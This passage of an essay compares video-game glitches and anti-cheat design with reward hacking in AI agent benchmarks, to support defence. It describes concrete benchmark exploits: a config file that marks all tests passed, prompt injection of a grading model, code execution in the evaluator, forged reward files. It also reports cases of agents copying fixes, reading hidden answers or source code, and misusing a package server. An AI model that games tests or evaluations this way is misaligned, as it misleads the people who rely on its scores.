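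40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

If the level has a floor at −25,536, the game also finds one at 40,000, far outside the map. More generally, the floor check treats *x* and *x* + 65,536*k* as the same place for any whole number *k*, so invisible copies of the level's floors repeat in a grid in every direction. The copies have no walls or objects because the checks for those use the full number.

The game splits each frame's movement into four steps and cancels the movement if a step would end where there is no floor. To travel between copies of the map, Mario needs a speed of about 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame, so that every step lands on a copied floor. Building up that speed with other glitches can take 12 hours. Players do this to cross levels in runs that restrict which buttons they may press. The programmers had assumed that nobody could get that far from the map, which would have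 made the floor check safe.

### Eight classes of flaw in agent benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest equivalent for AI agents. It sorts reported cases of reward hacking by root cause. In one case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's history. The classification was made to guide BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for exploits in benchmarks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks.

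They arrived at eight classes, which they number V1 to V8:

- **V1, isolation failure.** The agent and the verifier share an environment. SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container (a sealed-off workspace) as the agent's code. The agent can add a configuration file that pytest, the program that runs the tests, loads automatically. The benchmark restores the official test files before scoring but leaves new files alone, and this one changes every reported result to "passed".
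- **V2, answers shipped with the test.** The agent can find the solution. One part of NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, has 5,000 questions in a public code repository, together with their answers.
- **V3, remote code execution into the evaluator.** The verifier runs something the agent wrote. AgentBench passes some answers to a Python function that executes whatever text it receives. An agent can submit an "answer" that replaces the comparison with one that always succeeds.
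- **V4, prompt injection of the judge.** WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a language model grade some answers, and pastes the agent's answer straight into the grading instructions. The answer can include an instruction to mark it correct.
- **V5, weak string matching.** Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the expected word or number. A single answer that lists every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", passes a lot of them.
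- **V6, evaluation logic gaps.** The check tests something easier than the task. MLE-bench, which sets machine-learning competitions, returns no score at all if its scorer crashes, and later code doesn't treat a missing score as a failure. A submission that crashes the scorer therefore avoids failing.
- **V7, trusting untrusted output.** The verifier relies on something the agent could have produced. In FrontierSWE, a scoring program writes the reward to a file and another program reads it. The agent can write to that file beforehand, and if the scoring program stops early, the agent's number stands.
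- **V8, excessive permissions.** The agent has powers that the task doesn't require. Part of AgentBench runs with full administrator rights and a connection to the software that controls all the containers on the host machine. This rarely breaks a benchmark by itself, but it lets another exploit spread much further.

### How the two lists compare

Six of the eight classes have at least a rough partner among the Mario glitches.

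| Flaw in agent benchmarks | Nearest Mario cause and example | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| V1 Isolation failure | Incomplete cleanup: the invisible vine | A reset leaves something behind |
| V2 Answers shipped with the test | None | |
| V3 Code execution in the evaluator | Memory error: a 45-second run of *Super Mario World* | Input ends up running as code |
| V4 Prompt injection of the judge | None | |
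| V5 Weak string matching | Number truncation: parallel universes | The check discards the part of the value that mattered |
| V6 Evaluation logic gaps | Mishandled exceptional case: a character on the castle roof runs off or vanishes | The program carries on after something nobody planned for |
| V7 Trusting untrusted output | Early check, late use: the zero-second race | The program relies on old information without checking it again |
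| V8 Excessive permissions | Bad boundary: the castle roof without 120 stars | Somewhere off limits turns out to be open |

V3 has the closest match. In the *Super Mario World* run, the player SethBling places objects so precisely that their positions leave a particular address in memory. SethBling then triggers a memory error that makes the game jump to that address and run the closing credits. An agent does much the same thing, with less effort, when it submits code as its answer to AgentBench.

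V6 also has a good counterpart, because games and graders are both designed to keep running. Forward and colleagues point out that this makes sense for players, who would rather see something strange than lose their progress in a crash. Someone running thousands of agent tasks also doesn't want one crash to stop the whole test. The grader can carry on with the other tasks, but it should give zero to the task that crashed it.

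V2 has no counterpart among the glitches because a Mario cartridge contains no answer that would let the player skip playing. The closest equivalent is the wallhack in online games, which also reads hidden information. V4 has no counterpart because no part of the cartridge judges whether an argument is convincing, although V3 involves a similar confusion of data with instructions. The researchers found no glitches in security features because these four games had none. A cartridge doesn't need protection from its player, whereas most of the BenchJack classes concern what an agent can read or write.

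BenchJack has no separate class for the largest group of Mario glitches, but the examples for V1 and V7 depend on order and leftover state. One exploit needs a file to survive a reset, and the other needs a file to exist before the scorer runs. A builder who checks only where the agent can write may miss that timing matters too.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer with a category called sequence manipulation, in which an agent skips required steps, for example by forging a completion marker for an earlier stage. A glitch in level 8-4 of *Super Mario Bros.* is a good counterpart. The game keeps a single variable for where the pipes on the current screen lead, and updates it as the screen scrolls. A player can run past a pipe until the variable changes, then turn back and enter it. The pipe should return Mario to the start of the level but instead takes him to the underwater area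 that comes later.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they act rather than by cause, such as on the surface features of an answer, the evaluator, or the surrounding tools and logs. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 recorded exploits, sorts them by the agent's strategy. Its most common label, used in 2,243 of the records, is "hollow implementation", meaning a solution that passes every test but contains no meaningful logic. This label describes the result well, but developers can't tell from it whether to add tests, hide them or protect them.

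Flaws are easier to act on when they are sorted by cause. Wang and colleagues turned their classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. To check for V6, for instance, the builder runs an agent that submits nothing, and any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw.

### How speedrunners record a find

The TASVideos entry for "small fiery Mario" shows how detailed a good record can be. *Super Mario Bros.* stores Mario's size and upgrades in separate variables. When an enemy hits him, the game clears his upgrades immediately but changes his size only after finishing all its collision checks. If a large Mario touches the boss and the switch that ends the level on the same frame, the game clears his upgrades, starts the end-of-level sequence, and never shrinks him. From then on, the two variables no longer match. Mario is large but dies from one hit, and a mushroom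 makes him shrink instead of grow.

That record gives the precondition (both contacts on one frame), the effect and the cause. According to the record, a later version of the game, *Super Mario All-Stars*, appears to have fixed the glitch but still uses two variables. This detail is useful to glitch hunters because the underlying weakness remains, and another sequence of events might expose it.

Steps for reproducing a glitch need to be precise enough for a stranger to repeat. The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario Bros. (NES)* describes how to walk through a wall in level 1-4. It gives the place to stop, the space to leave between the wall and the edge of the screen (about half a block), and the direction to hold while jumping. It also includes screenshots, an emulator file that replays the inputs, and a section on other versions. The glitch still works in *All-Stars* and *Super Mario Bros.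 Deluxe*, but in *Deluxe* the player also has to duck.

Versions matter because a glitch may behave differently on different machines. The original *Super Mario 64* crashes if the camera enters a parallel universe, so some routes through parallel universes only work on Nintendo's later re-release for the Wii. Ukikipedia's table of the game's 15 main courses lists whether players can reach a parallel universe from each one, in which versions, and by what method. Unknowns are marked in the table, such as whether the method for one course works in every version or only in the re-release.

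Glitch hunters often have to guess at causes, and they tend to label their guesses as such. Super Mario Wiki says that the instant "game over" at 128 lives is "most likely" an overflow. For a different glitch, The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* prints the faulty code, a function that limits Mario's forward speed on a shell but not his backward speed. Builders of agent environments usually have the source code, so they should be able to confirm causes this way much more often than speedrunners can.

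### A catalogue entry for an agent exploit

To fit AI agents, the speedrunners' format needs to record separately whether an exploit works and whether agents use it. A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) plays out the same way every time, but a language-model agent may exploit a task in one run and solve it honestly in the next. A fixed script can show that the exploit works, but it takes many runs to find out whether agents use it.

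*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, lists five things a defensible report of reward hacking should state: what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

An entry for the SWE-bench exploit might look like this:

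| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Tests that report themselves as passed |
| Where | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks; give the exact versions of the benchmark and of pytest |
| Effect | Every test counts as passed, but the bug is still there |
| Preconditions | The agent can add a file to the top folder of the project; the tests run in the same container as its code; the reset leaves new files in place |
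| Steps | Add a configuration file that changes each result to "passed"; submit the patch; run the official scoring. Attach the file and a script that does all this |
| Cause | Isolation failure (V1), with incomplete cleanup; confirmed in the source code |
| Reach | Almost every task in the benchmark |
| Found by | Wang and colleagues, who built it by hand |
| Use by agents | For each model: instructions, access to the scoring code, number of runs, number of exploits |
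| Ruling | The pass does not count if the agent changed how the tests report their results |
| Repair | What changed and when; whether the script still works; whether agents found another way in |
| Related entries | The reward file in FrontierSWE |

The cause field can hold two causes, unlike most of the coding in the Mario study. Recording both matters because a repair may remove only one. Deleting any configuration file the agent has added would stop this script, but the agent's code would still run alongside the tests, and another exploit might be possible. Similarly, *All-Stars* fixed small fiery Mario but kept the two variables.

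"Found by" and "use by agents" are separate fields because a researcher who builds an exploit has shown only that it is possible. An empty "use by agents" field means that nobody has checked yet whether agents use the exploit.

*Terminal Wrench* already supplies much of the data needed for such a catalogue. It covers 331 tasks and includes honest solutions and failed attempts as well as exploits, so a reader can compare an agent's exploits with its other attempts.

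### The earlier lists of specification gaming

AI researchers began a catalogue of their own years earlier. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined several existing collections of specification gaming examples into one public list and invited others to add to it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list includes the *CoastRunners* boat and dozens of other cases going back to the 1980s.

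The list did a lot to persuade people that the problem was common, but it is less useful for repairing flaws. A public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has columns for the title, description, video or image, authors, original source and the person who suggested the case. It has no columns for the cause, software version, preconditions, repair or steps to reproduce the case.

The missing fields matter for *Q\*bert*, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks. In 2018, a program trained to score highly found a way to stop the game from moving on to the second round. The platforms blinked and the score climbed towards a million. The list quotes the researchers as saying this happened "for a reason unknown to us". Players later reproduced the bug in TASes. According to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, it involves stepping on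 certain blocks just before the level changes, which makes the end of the level repeat and add points each time. The list's entry lacks both the preconditions and the mechanism that the players found.

Some of the descriptions do contain enough to infer a cause, and several would fit easily among the Mario glitches:

- A program that evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded them as zero. The landing got a perfect score. This resembles the overflow at 128 lives.
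- Simulated creatures sank into the floor between two steps of the simulation. The simulator pushed them out with some force, which gave them free energy. As in the wall moonwalk, the exploit lies in the correction.
- A program that repairs software deleted the file of correct outputs and then produced no output itself, so the comparison found no difference. This is an isolation failure (V1).
- The same program "repaired" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, which counts as sorted. This is a gap in the evaluation logic (V6).

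Many other entries fit neither scheme well. A robot arm meant to stack one Lego block on another was rewarded for raising the bottom face of the red block, so it turned the block upside down. A robot vacuum cleaner was rewarded for speed and penalised for hitting its bumper sensors, so it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. The code in these cases probably worked as written, but the score measured the wrong thing. The nearest Mario category is "correct but surprising behaviour", with 6% of the glitches, and V6 partly overlaps with it. A catalogue for agents should put these cases in their own class, because fixing them means changing the score rather than the code.

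### What a catalogue misses

A catalogue includes only the flaws that someone found and thought worth recording. Players discovered one of the vine glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* nearly 30 years after the game came out, according to Super Mario Wiki, and few benchmarks will ever get as much attention as that game.

People also differ in what they consider worth recording. In *Super Mario 64*, a rolling log drifts through a cliff if the player repeats a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times, which takes 36 days. The discoverer published this even though the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop repeated* says it has "no currently known purpose". A busy engineer would probably ignore a rounding error that small in an agent's environment. But the game's parallel universes also depend on a conversion that is harmless until someone finds a way to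 move fast enough.

The proportions in a catalogue therefore depend on where people looked as well as on which flaws exist. In the Mario study, errors of time and state cause 45% of the documented glitches, but the share could be quite different among undiscovered ones. The BenchJack classes have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues checked that the eight classes cover every incident they reviewed, but they had derived the classes from those same incidents, so an unreported exploit could belong to a ninth class.

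Publishing a catalogue also risks encouraging others to use the exploits, which speedrunners want but builders of agent environments usually don't. An agent with a network connection could read the catalogue as easily as some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's source code. A reasonable compromise is to publish each exploit's cause, preconditions and fix, but keep the working script private until the benchmark's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

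## Keeping game state and scoring out of the adversary's reach

Moving the scoring to a machine that the adversary can't reach removes whole groups of flaws, including some that nobody has found yet, while fixing flaws one at a time removes only the known ones. Online games have worked like this since the 1990s. Gaffer On Games' *What Every Programmer Needs To Know About Game Networking* explains that in *Quake* (1996), the game existed only on the server, and each player's machine displayed an approximation of it.

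### How an authoritative server works

Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)* gives the basic rule as "don't trust the player". If the server accepts whatever position a client reports, a modified client can report (10,10) and, a second later, (20,10), even if there is a wall in between. Under server-authoritative design, the client can only send a request to move, such as one square to the right. The server then calculates the new position, (11,10), and sends it back.

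The shooter *Valorant*, from the developer Riot Games, does this many times a second. Two of its technical leads, deWet and Straily, describe the process:

1. The client sends the player's inputs to the server, along with the movement it calculated from them. It also moves the character on the player's screen immediately, without waiting for a reply.
2. The server places each update in a queue and runs its own simulation in fixed steps, 128 per second. The client uses steps of the same length, because two 5-millisecond physics updates give a slightly different result from one 10-millisecond update.
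3. If the server's result differs from the client's, the server sends a correction and the client has to adopt it.
4. The server broadcasts the new state of the game to every player.

If a player's update arrives late, the server usually continues the game as if the player were still holding the same keys, and the result becomes the official game state. Only the player with the bad connection sees a correction.

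Alangari and Alharbi report a small test of the idea by a researcher named Lehtonen. In the first version of a simple guessing game, the client calculated who had won and sent the result to the server, so a cheater could win by altering one message. Lehtonen then moved the calculation to the server, and the same alteration had no effect.

Keeping game state on the server adds delay. If a message takes 50 milliseconds each way, a client that waits for the server moves the character a tenth of a second after the key press. Players of shooters notice much shorter delays. In Riot's experiments with evenly matched experts, a 10-millisecond change was enough to turn a 90% win rate for one player into a 90% win rate for the other. Operators therefore hide the delay as well as they can, but most ways of hiding it make a little cheating possible.

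### A movement check and its tolerance

According to AccelByte's *Server-Authoritative Game Logic to Prevent Cheating in Multiplayer Games*, the widely used Unreal Engine fully simulates ordinary running and jumping on the server, but developers who add custom movement such as a grappling hook have to validate it themselves. The simplest method is to check that each step is no longer than the game's rules allow.

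Suppose a character can run at 7 metres a second and the server updates every 50 milliseconds. The longest legal step is

7 × 0.05 = 0.35 metres.

A step of 0.3 metres passes the check, and a step of 2 metres fails. But messages arrive unevenly, so an honest player's step may look slightly too long. AccelByte's example code allows for this by multiplying the limit by 1.2, which raises it from 0.35 to 0.42 metres. AccelByte warns that a tighter limit may disconnect honest players. A cheater can therefore move 0.42 metres on every update without failing the check, and so run at 8.4 metres a second, 20% faster than honest players.

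A second check over a longer period would remove most of this advantage, because late messages shift movement from one update to the next without adding to the total. If the server allows 70 metres in ten seconds plus one spare step of 0.35 metres, the cheater gains only 0.5%. The server still needs the short check, because otherwise a player who stood still for nine seconds could use the whole allowance in one jump.

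Shooting creates a similar problem. A player with a delay of 80 milliseconds aims at where the target was 80 milliseconds ago, so the server keeps a short history of positions, moves the target back to where the shooter saw it, and tests the shot there. The client reports when it fired, and a modified client can report a false time. AccelByte suggests that the server go back no further than about 200 milliseconds on good connections. In that time, a target running at 7 metres a second covers 1.4 metres, which is often enough to get behind a wall. A cheater who picks the best moment in that window can still hit someone who had already reached cover.

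### Withholding what the player can't see

Server authority stops a client from falsifying the game state, but it doesn't stop a wallhack, which reads enemy positions that the server has already sent. To counter this, Riot built a system called Fog of War for *Valorant*, which withholds an enemy's position from a player's client until the client needs to display it.

It was difficult to decide when the server should send a player information about an enemy. Paul Chamberlain, who led the game's anti-cheat work, first had the server draw a single line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each enemy. If a wall blocked the line, the server sent nothing. This failed when a door frame hid an enemy's middle but not their arm, so enemies appeared too late. Ten lines per enemy worked better but still missed some cases and took ten times as much computation.

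In the final version, the server enlarges the space around a moving enemy according to their speed and the expected network delay, so that it sends their position just before they come round a corner. It also uses a precomputed table that divides the map into blocks and records which blocks are visible from which others. The server treats an enemy as visible if any part of their block can be seen from any part of the player's block. Table lookups are quick and, along with some smaller improvements, cut the system's share of the server's processing time from 50% in the prototype to under 2%.

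Both ideas deliberately reveal slightly more than the player should see. If the server looks 100 milliseconds ahead, for example, an enemy running at 7 metres a second shows up on a wallhack while still 0.7 metres behind the corner. Chamberlain therefore claims only that the system greatly reduces the time for which enemy positions are available, not that it ends wallhacks.

Chamberlain also wrote wallhacks to test the system and built dashboards showing how often the server revealed each character in real matches. The server was revealing one character, Jett, much more often than it should have. The cause was one of Jett's abilities, which started a sound that kept looping inaudibly.

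### Legal inputs and faulty rules

An authoritative server can't detect who or what produced a legal input, so an aimbot that sends ordinary mouse movements looks like a player with very good aim. Insider Gaming describes a "pixelbot", popular with cheaters in Brazil, that needs no hidden information because it reads the picture on the screen, finds an enemy's outline and moves the mouse to it. Over one Christmas holiday, when Riot had fewer people available to respond, the share of Brazilian *Valorant* matches with a detected cheater rose from just under 5% to around 12%.

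The server also enforces any errors in the game itself. Dot Esports reported that a faulty wall on the *Valorant* map Ascent let players heal teammates and detect enemies on the other side, and that Riot removed the map from ranked play while it investigated. Players could do this with an unmodified client and legal inputs, because the server was correctly calculating results from a faulty map. Most of the Mario glitches would still work if the game ran on a server, for the same reason.

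### Why games also guard the player's machine

A server receives little information about what happens on the player's machine, so many operators also install anti-cheat software there. In *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Chamberlain presents this as the second of three layers. Riot first designs the game to resist cheating, then makes cheats expensive to develop, and finally detects and bans the remaining cheaters.

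Early cheats ran as ordinary programs. When developers began blocking those, cheat makers started running cheats in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read and change the memory of every program. Anti-cheat developers responded with their own kernel drivers. A cheat that starts before the anti-cheat can hide from it, so some games also require Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unapproved software while the computer starts. Riot's anti-cheat, Vanguard, traditionally loads with Windows and keeps running even when nobody is playing.

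The owner of a computer normally wants its defences to work, but a cheater will switch them off and help the attack. NCC Group calls protecting the client a losing battle that slows cheat developers down, "but not by much".

The best measurements suggest it slows them down rather more than that. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooters in late 2023. They changed game files, injected code, attached debugging tools and tried to load unauthorised drivers, then recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked each attempt, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing. They also collected cheat prices from 21 websites and recorded for 37 days whether sellers on nine sites listed their cheats as working.

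| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Strength (1.1 is best) | Average time cheats were working |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 1.1 | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 1.2 | 70% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 2.4 | 74% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 2.6 | 72% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Ordinary program | 3.1 | 86% |
| *Battlefield 1* | Almost entirely on the server | 3.2 | 98% |

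Across the 11 games, stronger anti-cheat correlated with higher cheat prices (0.948) and with cheats working for less time (−0.765). Player count had almost no correlation with cheat prices. Running in the kernel wasn't enough by itself, since *Warzone*'s anti-cheat failed every kernel-level test and ranked below *Overwatch 2*'s, which has no kernel driver.

Even so, cheats were on sale for every game, and at least one *Valorant* cheat stayed up throughout the 37 days. The correlations rest on only 11 games, and the ranking partly reflects how harshly each game punished the testers. Collins and colleagues left out cheats that need special hardware. They also left out server-side detection, which puts *Battlefield 1* at a disadvantage. Their results support the claim that strong client-side defences make cheating more expensive and less reliable, but don't show how many people cheat in each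 game.

### Vanguard and the motherboard flaw

Cheaters then turned to hardware. A direct memory access (DMA) card plugs into a computer and reads its memory without going through the processor or Windows, so anti-cheat software in the kernel may never detect it. The main defence is the IOMMU, a component that controls which parts of memory each device can access.

In 2025, Riot's researchers found that this defence was sometimes off when it appeared to be on. The software built into some motherboards reported to Windows that memory protection was active from start-up, but had failed to start the IOMMU properly. A card could then insert code before Windows and Vanguard loaded. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 17, 2025) credits two Riot employees with the discovery and lists ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and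 MSI as affected. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which most attackers lack but someone cheating on their own PC already has.

The manufacturers issued updates, and Riot Games began blocking some players from *Valorant* until they installed them. Riot said it might also require the updates for everyone in the game's top ranks.

Some cheaters kept cheating by disguising their cards as ordinary storage drives. In May 2026, a Vanguard update reportedly blocked most of these cards, and Riot posted a photograph of a pile of them, congratulating the owners of "a brand new $6k paperweight". PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* repeated a claim from social media that the cards stopped working altogether until their owners reinstalled Windows. Many people took the joke to mean that Riot was disabling computers.

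Riot replied the next day that Vanguard "does not damage hardware or disable your devices", as Futurism's *Riot Games Denies Using Anti-Cheat Software That Bricks Hackers’ Computers* reported. According to GamingHQ (2026), the update requires affected players to keep the IOMMU on to start *Valorant*. They can switch it off and use the card for something else, but the game won't run. This is much milder than the joke suggested, but Riot might have expected people to take the joke literally, given how much control it asks for over their computers.

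### Objections to guarding the client

The older complaint about anti-cheat software is that it invades players' privacy. Dorner and Klausner, as summarised by Alangari and Alharbi, compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system. They found clear similarities to rootkits in two of the systems, Vanguard and FACEIT AC, including drivers that load at start-up, extensive scanning of other programs and continuous logging of hardware identifiers. In a legal analysis, Greidanus argues that scanning outside the game's own process generally requires informed consent under EU law, and that most games' privacy policies describe their anti-cheat too vaguely for players to give that consent.

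After objections in 2020, Riot published an explanation of how Vanguard works, raised the maximum reward for reporting flaws in it and let players turn it off, according to TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off*. Since June 24, 2026, players have also been able to set Vanguard to start and stop with the game if their PC runs a recent version of Windows 11 and passes Riot's security checks, according to GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026). The conditions include Secure Boot and a working IOMMU, according to 3DM's *拳头反作弊Vanguard追加新功能 可设置只在游戏时启动* (2026). Presumably Riot no longer needs to watch the whole start-up if it can verify that the computer started cleanly. But the driver still runs in the kernel during play, so the change addresses only part of the objection.

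The other complaint is that these systems block honest players, and Riot accepts that they sometimes do. It says a restriction doesn't necessarily mean it suspects the player of cheating, only that the computer's configuration is too similar to those cheaters use. That is reasonable as a security policy, but it's frustrating for honest players, who may have to update a motherboard before they can play.

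Hardware bans are harder to defend if they hit the wrong person. In October 2026, a player claimed to have inherited a *Valorant* ban by buying a used processor (Litchfield, 2026, *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*). The head of Riot's anti-cheat team disputed parts of the story, and Riot specifically denied that a ban spreads from one component to the others in the same PC (Kicevski, 2026, *Riot Says VALORANT Hardware Bans Don't Spread From One PC Part to Others*). The case remains unproven, but hardware bans do have a weakness, because parts change hands and bans don't automatically expire when they do.

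### Separating an agent from its verifier

The SWE-bench flaw described earlier is the agent equivalent of a game client that reports its own hits. According to Wang and colleagues, the boundary that failed was between the evaluator and test output that the submission could alter. Running the tests in a fresh container would not have fixed this, because the harmful file came in with the submission.

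A server-authoritative version of a coding task might work like this:

1. The agent works on its own machine, which has the project and the tools it needs but no scoring code and no answers.
2. When the agent finishes, the environment stops that machine and copies out only the declared outputs, such as changes to a list of named source files. It discards everything else, including new configuration files and programs still running in the background.
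3. A second machine adds those outputs to a clean copy of the project and runs the resulting program.
4. The verifier, on a third machine, sends test inputs to the program and compares what comes back with answers that only the verifier holds. It then records the score.

Under this design, a submitted program that returns a wrong answer can't mark it as correct. The list of declared outputs would also have kept out the file used in the SWE-bench exploit.

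The fourth step takes the most work. Programmers usually write tests that run in the same process as the code they test, and many of these tests call internal functions that a separate machine can't easily reach. Rewriting them for thousands of tasks may be impractical. A builder who has to keep the tests and the code together should still restrict which files the agent may submit, but should trust the results less, because the submitted code runs in the same place as the tests that score it.

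In METR's kernel task, a verifier on another machine would have kept the correct answer out of o3's reach and measured the time itself.

It could also have applied an equivalent of the movement check. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. A processor that can perform 100 trillion operations a second needs at least 1.4 milliseconds, so a program that appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds has not done the work by that method. As in the game, the check catches impossible results but misses a cheat that stays just inside the limit, so the separate clock is more effective.

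### Keeping the answers out of reach

The environment shouldn't send the solution to the agent's machine, just as a game server shouldn't send the positions of hidden enemies. If the solution is on the machine, hiding it in an obscure folder or forbidding access is a weak defence, particularly when the agent has administrator rights. The agent also shouldn't have access to less obvious copies, such as those in a software project's later history or on a public web page.

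Riot's table of visible blocks suggests listing what an agent needs for each task before the run and having the environment supply only that. Riot's system errs toward revealing too much, because an enemy who appears late ruins a fight. A builder should usually withhold information when unsure, since one leaked answer can invalidate the result. But an agent that lacks a file it needs can't finish honestly, and a missing file prompted the first note on OpenAI's package server.

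Feedback can also leak an answer. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the agent has unlimited guesses. Finding it takes about 500 guesses on average if the verifier returns only "wrong", but at most ten if it returns "too high" or "too low". In general, *k* yes-or-no results can distinguish up to 2^*k* possible answers. Builders should therefore limit the number of submissions, or give detailed feedback only on practice tests and use a separate set of tests for the final score.

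Anything that connects the two sides must also be secured. Gambetta notes that an authoritative server can have vulnerabilities, and the agent that copied a hidden software package at OpenAI reached it through a flaw in the feature for sending the package test inputs. The link should do as little as possible. For example, a verifier that only compares a submitted number is much easier to secure than one that runs submitted text.

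### The advantage of owning the whole machine

Unlike a game operator, the designer of an agent's environment usually owns every machine involved and can choose where to put the boundary. The designer can record everything, delete the workspace after each run and start the next from a clean copy, without needing access to a player's private computer. The nearest equivalent in games is cloud gaming, in which the client also runs on the operator's hardware and the player receives only video. This would stop cheats that read the client's memory, but not pixelbots, which need only the video. Alangari and Alharbi therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that cloud gaming could end the arms race as we know it.

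Delay also matters much less. Gambetta observes that a client that simply waits for the server works well for slow, turn-based games, and most language-model agents already work in turns. They send a command and wait for the result. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to them, so the environment doesn't have to predict their moves, accept their timestamps or add 20% to a limit. (Robots and agents that play fast games are exceptions.)

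Defences that only make cheating harder or more expensive are less useful against agents. A *Valorant* cheat that works half the time and costs a lot will put off many buyers. An agent in training doesn't have to buy its exploits, and training can reinforce even one that rarely succeeds. Designers should therefore focus on removing access to game state and scoring rather than making it inconvenient.

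Owning the environment helps only if the designer uses that control. OpenAI owned the package server that its agents turned into a message board. Designers also lose some control when training runs share machines and services, as they often do because separate ones for every attempt are slow and expensive. On a public leaderboard where entrants run the test on their own computers and send in the scores, the organiser has the same problem as a game that lets clients report their own hits. The organiser can regain most of the advantage by asking for the outputs and scoring them centrally, although this won't reveal whether a person helped to produce them.

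A designer can also be wrong about which protections are on, just as Windows had the wrong status for the IOMMU. Before each run, a short program should try the actions that the agent must be unable to perform, such as opening an outside website, reading the answer file or writing to the verifier's machine. If any attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start. Chamberlain's home-made wallhacks used the same idea, which is much easier to automate when the designer owns the machine.

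Isolating the verifier from the agent doesn't fix flaws in the tests, which are the equivalent of the faulty wall on Ascent. If the tests accept a program that does nothing useful, even a perfectly isolated verifier will give it full marks.

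## Searching for exploits and repairing them before release

A verifier that runs on its own machine can still have flaws, and the builder needs to find them before an agent does. Speedrunners have the most experience with this kind of search, although they look for flaws to use rather than repair.

### How glitch hunters search

In the TASVideos discussion *How to find glitches/bugs ?*, an experienced maker of tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) told a newcomer that there are two ways to find glitches, "Pure luck" and "ENDLESS TESTINGS". The discussion illustrates how much testing this can take. Some games store a character's position in steps of 1/256 of a pixel, so if the character can bump into an object anywhere in a four-pixel window, a thorough tester tries all 4 × 256 = 1,024 positions.

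Emulators make searching for exploits practical because a tester can reload the same saved state as often as necessary. *The Gold Split #18*, a guide to making tool-assisted speedruns, also lists a memory watch, which shows the numbers the game is storing. Glitch hunters change those numbers by hand to learn what each one does.

Speedrun.com's guide *Glitch Hunting* suggests using such editing to test whether a glitch would be useful before searching for it. For example, a runner who hopes to skip a boss fight by leaving the map can first edit the game to put the character outside the map and see whether that ends the fight. If it doesn't, there is no point in looking for a way out. Someone testing an agent's environment can likewise change a suspicious file by hand and, if the score changes, look for a way an agent could change the file.

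Trying every input is impossible. The Nintendo 64 controller has 14 buttons, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 combinations per frame. *Super Mario 64* runs at 30 frames a second, so one second of play allows 16,384^30 different input sequences. A member of TASVideos points out that this number is more than 100 digits long.

Hunters therefore look where the programmers probably didn't test. They often try to make two unrelated things happen on the same frame. In a *Winx Club* game for the PlayStation 2, opening the menu just as the character enters another room switches off the area's triggers, which lets the player leave the map. Hunters also start from known glitches. In the Japanese *Final Fantasy III*, swapping equipment during a battle could save the old item in the wrong part of the inventory. This seemed trivial until a player used it to change the characters' classes and teleport around the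 world.

Security researchers often use fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input), but Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters rarely do. They work mostly by reverse engineering (working out from the finished program how it operates), recreating glitches from isolated reports, and repeating odd actions to see if something goes wrong. One exception is a glitch in *Mega Man* so rare that a specially written bot tried random inputs for weeks before triggering it.

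An accidental discovery is useful if someone records it. In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks the way to the final dungeon. Two runners got through it in the high-definition remake in 2016, but nobody could explain how. Kotaku reports that one of them later did it again while software was recording the controller inputs, and other runners used the recording to develop a fairly reliable method. In the original game, according to Zelda Dungeon's *Wind Waker Barrier Skip Finally Discovered*, runners could not skip the barrier for 17 years, until they filled the game's memory with piles of arrows so that the barrier never loaded.

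An agent's trajectory is the same kind of recording, so a builder who keeps the trajectories of strange or failed runs can study an accident without waiting for it to happen again.

### Automated routes and automated testers

Speedrunners have automated route planning more successfully than glitch hunting. Groß and colleagues describe a route as a shortest path through a network of events, some of which must come before others. Finding the best route can be very hard. Lafond proved that choosing the order of stages in *Mega Man* belongs to a class of problems for which researchers don't expect a fast exact method. But a good route may be enough. The speedrunner JaV ordered the checkpoints in a *TrackMania* race with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best candidates so far. JaV then drove the resulting routes to rule out impossible ones, and the work improved the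 leaderboard times.

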